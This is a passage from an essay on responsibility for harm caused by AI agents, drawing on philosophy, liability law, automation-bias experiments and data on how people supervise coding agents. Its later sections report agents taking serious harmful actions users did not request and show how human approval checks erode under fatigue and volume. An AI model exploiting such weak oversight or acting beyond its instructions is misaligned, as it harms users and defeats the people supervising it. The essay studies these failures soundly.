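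The reply does not justify blame when deploying the agent was reasonable. For example, nobody would deserve blame if the retailer had tested the agent thoroughly, capped its output and checked a sample of messages every hour, but ten customers had still received false cancellations.

It is doubtful that anything is missing in that case. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the radio delay. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He thinks a learning machine's mistake is different because the machine made the decision. But if the machine cannot be responsible either, it is hard to see why its decision should make people look for a culprit when a sandstorm would not.

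Some philosophers therefore doubt that the gap has much to do with AI. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces to one of two older problems: how to divide responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, or whether a group can itself be responsible. The refund case supports this view, because the hard part is finding out who at the retailer decided what, as it is after many accidents that involve no AI.

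### Responsibility accepted in advance

Another reply is that someone can agree to answer for a machine before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous military robot does, even without any other causal link to its actions. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do.

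The retailer could name a vice-president who is responsible for every message its AI agents send. Customers would know whom to contact, and the vice-president would have a reason to ask about tests and sending limits. The arrangement is fair if the vice-president accepts it freely, has the power to stop the system and is suitably paid for the risk.

It is less clear what the vice-president would then be responsible for. A promise can create a duty to explain, apologise and put things right, but it can't make a careful person careless. If the agent fails despite every precaution, the vice-president owes the customers a response but does not deserve blame.

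The same arrangement may be unfair from the start for a junior employee who signs because company policy requires it. National Law Review advises making the employee who deployed an agent responsible for its mistakes. Porter and colleagues hold that a fair role must be feasible, so this advice is reasonable only if that employee can test the agent, limit it and switch it off.

A role can also forbid a person from delegating a decision at all. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that judges and doctors owe a human decision to the people whose lives they affect most deeply, even if an AI would reach the same conclusion as a human expert. A judge who let software choose a life sentence would therefore act wrongly even if the sentence were correct. A retailer's refund emails are much less serious.

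### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that philosophers have the problem backwards, because harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people rather than none.

This claim depends on a sense of responsibility that Kiener calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

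Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that someone who fails to do what they had reason to do still has a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who misses a promised trip to the beach should take the child the next day, or at least apologise. A driver who could not avoid hitting a child should, as the next best thing, answer to the family.

With an AI system, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener lists engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, executives and users. Each may have made only a small contribution, but no one becomes less answerable just because more people are involved. A small contribution can weaken the duty to answer without removing it. Someone is not answerable for a crash if their backup system would have caused it but never came into play.

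This gives a sensible verdict on the employee in the clear-instruction version. The employee set the system running and had a duty not to mislead customers, so "the bot did it" is not an adequate reply, but "I tested it, and this is how it failed" might be. The retailer's managers, the software vendor and the model developer would owe explanations too.

Kiener admits that this abundance creates a dilemma, because nobody can realistically question everyone involved, and singling out a few people would be arbitrary. He returns to the idea of taking responsibility. If a suitable person volunteers, others can fairly hold that person answerable. The volunteer was already answerable, so they aren't creating responsibility from nothing. One named executive with a good explanation would help 18,000 customers more than a list of every engineer who contributed.

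One objection is that Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame, which is different from answerability. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap because no one needs to be. Kiener asks why, if a fair system made people answer for harm, anyone would also need blame when no one was at fault. This is persuasive for refund emails, but less so for Sparrow's massacre, where relatives may reasonably want more than an explanation.

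Kiener's account could also make things worse for people with little power. An employee whose manager summons them to explain a public failure may not notice the difference between answering for it and taking the blame.

### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the human operator as a crumple zone that absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation.

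Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water escape, and backup water could not get through because a maintenance worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier.

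The control room had no indicator for the closed valve and no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. Surrounded by alarms, the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded there was too much water, and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this explanation distracted from people with more control. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

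Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), which Elish co-wrote, gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had put the plane into a stall from which it never recovered. They made a basic flying error, but because of automation they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in a storm with unreliable instruments.

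Neither case shows that operators are innocent whenever a system is badly designed. Elish identifies a pattern of misplaced blame but doesn't offer a rule for placing it correctly. The two conditions, control and knowledge, help to place it. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the controls but lacked the knowledge to use them well, while the managers knew about the clogged pipe and had the power to shut the reactor down.

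If the retailer disciplined the employee in Walter's account but left the agent's access unchanged, the employee could become a moral crumple zone, even though the instructions did contain a mistake.

### What counts as control?

If approving each action is sometimes meaningless, what kind of control is enough? "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) turned the slogan into two design requirements.

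Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven extend the philosophical concept of guidance control from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and they would have acted differently given a good reason to.

The first requirement, **tracking**, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The second, **tracing**, is that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

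The refund system failed at tracking. The retailer had a strong reason not to give customers false information, but the system kept sending messages for hours despite thousands of service requests that were evidence of the problem. If it had stopped automatically after an unusual number of complaints, it would have been more responsive to that reason, without anyone having to approve emails.

It may also have failed at tracing. The employee may have understood the refund policy but not the software, while the IT department may have understood the software but never seen the instructions. In that case nobody understood enough, and the fault lies mainly with whoever deployed the system under those conditions.

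Under this account, a supervisor who never overrules an agent can still control it if the agent reliably does what the supervisor has good reason to want and the supervisor understands how it could fail. A person's calculated influence on an outcome is therefore a poor guide to whether they were in control.

The tracking requirement does not determine whose reasons should take priority if, for example, a developer wants an agent to settle complaints quickly and the retailer wants accuracy. Tracing a decision to "at least one human" could also produce the scapegoat Elish describes if a firm chooses that human for convenience. The person therefore needs real power over the system as well as knowledge of it. It is fair to blame a supervisor who had both and neglected an obvious precaution, but not one who had neither.

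### Liability without blame

Blaming people means claiming that they fell short in some way, but a court can order a company to pay without making that claim. Matthias's argument seems to threaten both moral responsibility and legal liability because he mostly treats them together.

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) distinguishes three grounds for liability. A party may be liable because it was at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefits from the activity. The second and third can justify strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. The retailer saves money by automating its emails, can limit what the system does, and can insure itself or spread the cost of accidents over many sales. If it has to pay whenever its agent misleads a customer, the customer is compensated and the retailer has a reason to consider whether the agent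 is worth using at all.

None of this would justify strict liability for the employee, who gains little from the automation and could lose years of savings over a single incident.

Vicarious liability also makes an employer pay without being at fault, but only when an employee has committed a wrong, and no employee has in the clear-instruction version. No reasonable care could have prevented the harm in that version, so only some form of strict liability would make the retailer pay for it.

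Maritime law goes further and doesn't require a human defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) explains that courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. They can do this because the ship's owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks the ship is guilty. The paper suggests something similar for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner is gone. This makes sense for an agent with assets and no owner, but the refund system had an owner whom customers could easily find.

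Custers and colleagues propose a legal counterpart to Kiener's abundance. Courts could assume that everyone involved in a complex technology is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. The proposal also includes partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem that one cannot fix. Partial duties suit supervisors well, because an employee with no power to stop an agent can still report the problem. The presumption of liability would be dangerous if it applied to employees personally, since they seldom have the records to prove their case. Custers and colleagues accept that their approach could discourage innovation.

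Criminal punishment is harder to separate from blame than liability for damages is, because a conviction condemns the person as well as penalizing them. It is therefore more urgent to shift criminal penalties away from people who had no control than to shift the duty to pay damages.

### Moving liability with control

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for drivers. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control a vehicle but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. If it speeds or runs a red light, the government can fine the company responsible for the self-driving feature or suspend the feature's authorisation.

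The protection has limits. A vehicle can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over within a set time. After that time, the user can be liable as a driver again, even if they ignored the demand. Users also keep duties unrelated to how the vehicle drives, such as insuring it.

A separate 2018 rule covers compensation. When an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who do not have to wait for anyone to establish blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

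Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations to take effect. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act would probably not have protected someone in the position of Uber's safety driver, because a test vehicle under human supervision is not an authorised self-driving one.

The rule is fair to users largely because it includes two safeguards. The government must first be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the user must get a clear warning and enough time before control returns. Office agents normally come with neither. For example, an employee who is asleep when an agent posts an alert at three in the morning has no chance to take control.

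A user-in-charge mainly chooses where to go, but an employee who writes an agent's instructions also shapes how it behaves. A similar rule for AI agents could protect employees when an approved agent departs from a sound instruction, but still hold them responsible for careless instructions and for failing to act on warnings when they had a real chance to.

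## Does being answerable make people check machines more carefully?

A rule that holds employees liable for ignoring warnings should give them a reason to read them. In laboratory tasks, people often catch more of a machine's errors when they expect to answer questions about the part of the job where those errors occur. But people who fear blame may also choose whatever will be easiest to defend afterwards, such as accepting a recommendation they doubt or ordering an unnecessary check.

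### Why expecting a question may help

An employee who expects a manager to ask "Why did you approve this?" may ask the same question first and find a weak point in time to fix it. Without that expectation, the employee can stop checking as soon as the work looks right.

Being answerable doesn't reliably make people more careful. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on many kinds of judgment and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and focus on how people reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

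The timing of the review announcement matters because an employee who has already approved the refund emails has a decision to defend. If the retailer announces the review the next morning, the employee will probably look for reasons why the approval was sensible.

The audience's views matter because people can simply adopt them. An employee who knows that the boss is proud of the new agent can easily satisfy the boss by finding nothing wrong with it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with real staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

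Judging supervisors only by results works badly when a machine seldom fails. If one message in 1,000 is wrong, a supervisor who approves 100 messages without reading any has about a 90% chance of approving no wrong ones (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A colleague who reads all 100 may have the same result and a lower output. A manager who asks how each of them checked the messages is more likely to tell them apart.

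Judging the process also has weaknesses. For example, a supervisor who has to complete a ten-point checklist can tick every point without opening the file. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the experiments, covers both the benefits and the blind spots.

Thinking more also doesn't always improve people's judgment. People who expect to justify a judgment sometimes give weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they are trying to use everything they know. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms that researchers have linked to accountability.

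### Students in a flight simulator

*Accountability and Automation Bias*, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), reports the experiment that bears most directly on machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads to **omission errors**, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and **commission errors**, in which a person follows a machine's instruction even though better information contradicts it.

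*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study of 80 students that used the same flight task and shows how common these errors are. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone, and report their position when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

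Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Opportunity for error | Average errors with the aid | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Six events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Six wrong instructions from the aid | 3.92 (65%) | – |

Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and 23% followed all six wrong instructions. On average, these students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so distrust alone evidently did not protect them. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Telling people to ignore it would therefore have made them worse at the job.

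In the 2000 experiment, some students were not accountable for anything. The others expected to justify one aspect of their work: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times, or how well they tracked the target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-related errors than those who were not accountable. Accountability for response times or tracking did not reduce these errors.

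The students held accountable for tracking or speed may have been trying just as hard. But the joystick took attention away from the gauges, and the quickest way to respond to an announcement is to follow its recommendation. An employer who judges an employee by how fast refund emails go out should expect something similar. The employee will feel accountable but have less reason to test the instructions.

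### Do professionals respond in the same way?

The result only partly holds for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

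An airline pilot already answers to passengers, an employer and a regulator, so a researcher's request for an explanation may add little. Feeling accountable may also not have caused the extra checking. The researchers found the link after the experiment, and careful pilots may both check more and say that they feel accountable. The null result gives employers reason to doubt that one more signature will make experienced staff careful, but the correlation does not prove that a stronger inner sense of duty would.

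Two smaller experiments support the more hopeful view. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more. But sharing with an agent is not the same as checking its work, and people could have shared more because they wanted to look cooperative.

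In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with automation. Most of what psychologists know about accountability comes from people who answer to others for decisions made without a machine.

### Incentives in recent experiments with AI

Newer experiments more often vary what people stand to gain. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which compared several incentive schemes among 180 participants, argues that overreliance on AI is not entirely people's own fault, because AI-assisted work is usually designed with poor incentives. The argument is easy to apply to a reviewer who earns the same for copying an answer as for working one out, since copying takes less effort. A bonus for correct answers may not change this, because if the AI is usually right, the reviewer can collect most of the bonus by agreeing with it.

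*Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a bonus that comes closer to rewarding the process. Participants judged whether an AI assistant's answers were right and described their strategy. The researchers then planned to have a second AI imitate that strategy on other questions. If this raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points, the participant would receive £6 and a place on a list of "super-contributors". One group knew about the money in advance, while the other expected only to be notified and listed. Participants could not win the bonus by guessing well, because their strategy had to work when the second AI used it on new questions.

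Neither design makes anyone liable, and losing a £6 bonus is much less serious than being sued. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents in Wiles's experiment could win or lose reward tickets, but none of them had to explain a missed error to a boss or a customer. Experiments of this kind can show that incentives change how people use AI, but they provide little evidence of what happens when the penalty is large, rare and months away.

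### When following is easier to defend

A supervisor who thinks an agent's recommendation is probably wrong can still have a personal reason to follow it. If they follow it and it is wrong, colleagues may blame the system, but if they overrule it and it was right, colleagues may ask why anyone would ignore a system that cost the firm so much.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model this problem in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They assume that a recommendation both informs decision-makers and acts as a default they are reluctant to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to release a defendant whom the software rates as high-risk. In their model, people therefore follow recommendations too often, and a designer can sometimes improve decisions by withholding the recommendation.

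A simpler calculation shows how blame can push a supervisor in either direction. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation costs the firm L, and departing from a right one costs D. The supervisor also expects personal blame, worth a for wrongly following and b for wrongly departing. Someone who wants to minimise the total expected cost should depart when

p × (L + a) > (1 − p) × (D + b), or p > (D + b) ÷ (L + D + a + b).

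If both mistakes cost the firm $100, the thresholds are:

| Blame the supervisor expects | Departs if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| $100 for wrongly departing | 67% |
| $100 for wrongly following | 33% |
| $100 for either mistake | 50% |

In the second row, a supervisor who is 60% sure that the machine is wrong will follow it anyway. In the third, a supervisor who is 60% sure that it is right will overrule it. The last row has as much blame as the middle two combined, but it doesn't distort the choice because the two kinds of blame balance. The distortion here comes from the difference between the penalties, not their size.

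In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare decisions about running a business with decisions about what figures to report to outsiders. They suggest that managers who have to report may weigh an algorithm's advice by how much they expect their audience to value it. This is sensible if the audience knows how accurate the algorithm is, but it is only a way to avoid blame if the audience is merely impressed by algorithms.

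### Judges with a risk score

Even without software, judges who set bail are blamed more for wrongly releasing people than for wrongly jailing them. If someone they release then commits a violent crime, the mistake may be in the news, but nobody finds out if someone they jailed would have caused no trouble.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where some cases came with a recommendation based on a risk score and others did not. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges could defend themselves by pointing to the recommendation if the defendant was arrested again.

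This looks like defensive compliance, but it may have improved some decisions. If fear of headlines was already making judges too strict, a recommendation that protected them from blame would have moved them closer to the choice they would have made without that fear. Whether the result was better depends on how accurate the scores were and which defendants benefited. In earlier work on Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode a lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate risk scores, so judges who depart from a recommendation are not necessarily checking it more carefully.

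### Physicians in front of mock jurors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how a jury might treat a doctor who uses AI. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

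When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted its advice were safer from blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care offered no similar protection. A physician who thought only about lawsuits would therefore have little reason to overrule the AI in either case. That could be good for patients if the AI is excellent, but if the AI is mediocre, it removes part of the reason for involving a physician in the decision.

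Radiologists face a more specific problem, because an AI leaves a record of its findings. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

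A radiologist who believes that a flag is a false alarm now has a reason to order another scan anyway. Disagreement from the AI hurt the radiologist's defense much more than agreement helped it. In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, compared with 50% when the AI agreed with the radiologist, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer participants sided with the patient when they also learned how often such an AI raises false alarms. Hospitals can therefore help their staff by keeping records of false alarm rates, and courts can help by admitting them as evidence.

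Participants in both experiments knew that a patient had come to harm. None were given the case of a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy person for a biopsy. The experiments can show which missed diagnosis looks worst to a jury, but not whether fear of juries leads doctors to make better decisions overall.

### When an extra check is easier to defend

Doctors were ordering tests to protect themselves long before AI. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists that David Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Many reported ordering unnecessary tests and referring patients elsewhere without a good medical reason. These doctors worked in fields with frequent lawsuits, at a time of high insurance premiums, and they may have wanted to make a point about malpractice law. Still, few would admit ordering unnecessary tests if the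 practice were rare.

An AI system can create more occasions for this. In *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022), Douer and Meyer conclude that people may interfere more than necessary when their system is far better than they are. They also conclude that managers may blame users who were right to trust the system, a risk the two had already pointed out at the cheese factory.

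Each of the two errors can make the other more likely. A manager who punishes an employee for rightly trusting a machine gives the other employees a reason to interfere with it.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes an amendment to the draft EU AI Act that the European Parliament proposed to prevent harmful interference. People overseeing a high-risk system would have to be able to override it, but should not interfere if that would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. This is sound advice for overseers who can tell whether interfering would do harm. Laux objects that the draft covered the competence of overseers in detail but included little on how to make their oversight effective, even though overseers may also have harmful incentives.

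### How people supervise a real agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs code. For most of its history, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. The user could approve, refuse, or change the settings so it asked less often. Anthropic's records of these choices are some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents at work, although Anthropic also sells the product.

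Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these figures:

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Plans for a task that users rejected | 39% |
| Users who had ever turned requests off, or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission requests turned off | 25% |

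Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI system decides whether to allow each action. The company suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, which it calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An approval rate of 97% is not enough by itself to establish how carefully a user checks an agent's requests. Suppose two users each receive 100 requests, three of them dangerous. One reads them all and rejects the three dangerous ones. The other rejects three at random and will usually approve all the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. Measuring care requires knowing which requests the user should have refused, and ordinary usage data does not include this.

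The 97% approval rate also leaves out the sessions that users watch least, those in which the agent no longer asks for permission. Users who have told the agent not to ask about routine commands are probably asked mostly about the more doubtful ones, which makes a 3% rejection rate look a little worse.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that these users haven't stopped paying attention altogether. A plan is short, comes before the work and involves choices the user cares about, whereas a request to run one of 80 commands is tedious to review and its dangers may be hard to see. But people may also reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another method, so a high rejection rate doesn't measure safety either.

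### A test with a known right answer

Anthropic also reports a study in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue well. But the testers who reached the later requests may also have been those who clicked through the earlier ones fastest, and Anthropic does not explain in its account how the research company decided when to insert the command.

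The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. Like Skitka's students who were held accountable for tracking, they had a reason to do well at something other than checking the machine. The study had no group that expected to explain its approvals, so we can't tell how much accountability would have helped. Adding one would cost little and would test whether accountability makes people check more carefully, which matters more to employers than the comparison between people and software.

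Real users may do better than these testers because a deleted database would be their own. They may also do worse because they will have seen thousands of harmless requests. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Anthropic's data from real sessions agrees with the study but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another AI model graded the harm, and the sample covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though this is hard to do after dozens of requests in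 one afternoon.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users do more of this as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that the use of automatic approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more, and that the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

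The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way, since an inattentive user would have no reason to interrupt more often. But an agent that works without asking also gives its user more to interrupt, and experienced users may set it harder tasks. People who had a bad experience early on may have stopped using the tool, leaving more trusting users in the later figures. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

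The interruption rate also omits the times when someone should have intervened and didn't. To measure those, researchers would have to insert known errors into longer tasks, as the testing company did with single commands, and record how soon people stopped the agent.

Watching an agent works best when people can undo its actions. The median turn in Claude Code, from the user's instruction until the agent stops, lasts about 45 seconds, and a programmer who then notices a mistake in a file can usually restore the old version. The retailer's system would have sent nearly 40 emails in that time, which no one could take back.

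## Why can a liable person or firm still supervise too little?

People who expect to pay for an agent's mistakes have a reason to check its work, but it may be too weak to justify the time. In the economic theory of accidents, which Steven Shavell and others developed for drivers and manufacturers, a precaution is worthwhile for society if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. People will take it, however, only if they would bear enough of that harm themselves.

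### What one check is worth

Suppose an AI agent proposes 200 actions a day, such as refunds and orders, and a supervisor called Marta has to approve each one. All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. One action in 100 is wrong, and each error that gets through costs 5,000 euros. A check takes three minutes of Marta's time, worth 3 euros, and catches 80% of errors. On average, a check therefore saves

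0.01 × 0.8 × €5,000 = €40.

Most of that saving goes to other people. Suppose Marta bears 5% of the harm, perhaps through a lost bonus, when the firm traces an error to her, which happens half the time. A check then gains her 40 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 euro. The check takes time worth 3 euros to her, which she could spend on work her boss notices, so she skips it.

Felt responsibility can make up the difference. If missing an error would upset Marta as much as losing 250 euros, a check is worth another 2 euros to her (0.01 × 0.8 × 250), which brings her gain up to the cost. With any stronger feeling, she checks. In general, she checks if

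q × d × (s × i × L + g) > c,

where q is the share of actions that are wrong, d is the share of errors a check catches, L is the loss from an error, s is her share of that loss, i is the chance that the firm identifies her, g is the felt cost of missing an error, and c is the cost of a check.

The felt cost is the hardest of these to estimate. The experiments by Wiles's and Nyilasy's teams measured responsibility in points out of 100, which do not convert into euros. Under the formula, though, even a modest change in feeling might matter, since Marta would check everything if her felt cost were 275 euros and nothing if it were 225. Real people change their behaviour less abruptly, but in a firm with many supervisors close to their thresholds, a new job title for the agent could noticeably reduce checking.

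### Better agents get fewer checks

Now suppose the developer improves the agent so that only one action in 1,000 is wrong.

| | 1% of actions wrong | 0.1% of actions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check | €40 | €4 |
| Marta's gain, apart from her feelings | €1 | €0.10 |
| Felt cost per missed error at which she breaks even | €250 | €3,625 |
| Checks needed to catch one error, on average | 125 | 1,250 |
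| Net benefit of checking all 200 actions | €7,400 a day | €200 a day |

A check is still worth slightly more than it costs, but Marta would check only if she felt more than 14 times as strongly about a missed error. Harsher liability would not be enough either, because a check would gain her only 2 euros even if she had to pay the full 5,000 euros whenever the firm identified her.

The better agent is still a good purchase. It causes 1,000 euros of losses a day if Marta checks nothing, while the worse agent costs 2,600 euros a day in checks and missed errors even if she checks everything. Skipping checks on a good agent is a small mistake as long as the stakes stay the same.

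But firms tend to give more important work to agents they trust. If the better agent handles transactions where an error costs 50,000 euros, a check again saves 40 euros. Marta's own gain is back to 1 euro, and she has even less reason to expect to find an error.

### Ten hours of checking

At three minutes each, 200 checks take ten hours. In an eight-hour day with no other duties, Marta could do only 160, no matter how conscientious she is or how much she fears a lawsuit.

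She could work faster, but she would probably catch fewer errors. If she caught only 17% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did early in a session, a check would save 8.50 euros at the original 1% error rate. If she caught 5%, as the testers did after 50 or more requests, it would save 2.50 euros, which is less than it costs. A firm that demands too many checks may therefore end up with checks that are not worth doing.

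The best evidence on what happens when there is more output than people have time to review comes from a software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product.

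The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Reviewing changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
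| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The numbers fit a shortage of time better than a loss of concern among reviewers. The share of pull requests with a human comment almost halved while the volume tripled, so the number with such a comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

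Reviewers also did not treat AI-written code more casually than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and after the target was set they received about 9% more human comments.

The case is limited evidence of poor supervision. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and late in the study the company deliberately began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The trends in review also come from one firm, with no comparison group. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

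Evidence from open-source projects is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got a formal review from a human other than the author. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents.

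Marta's limit of 160 checks is partly the firm's choice. With the worse agent, each extra check costs 3 euros in wages and prevents 40 euros of losses, so the firm should hire a second supervisor. The software company had a similar choice and expanded its pool of reviewers by half while its output tripled.

### Approving without deciding
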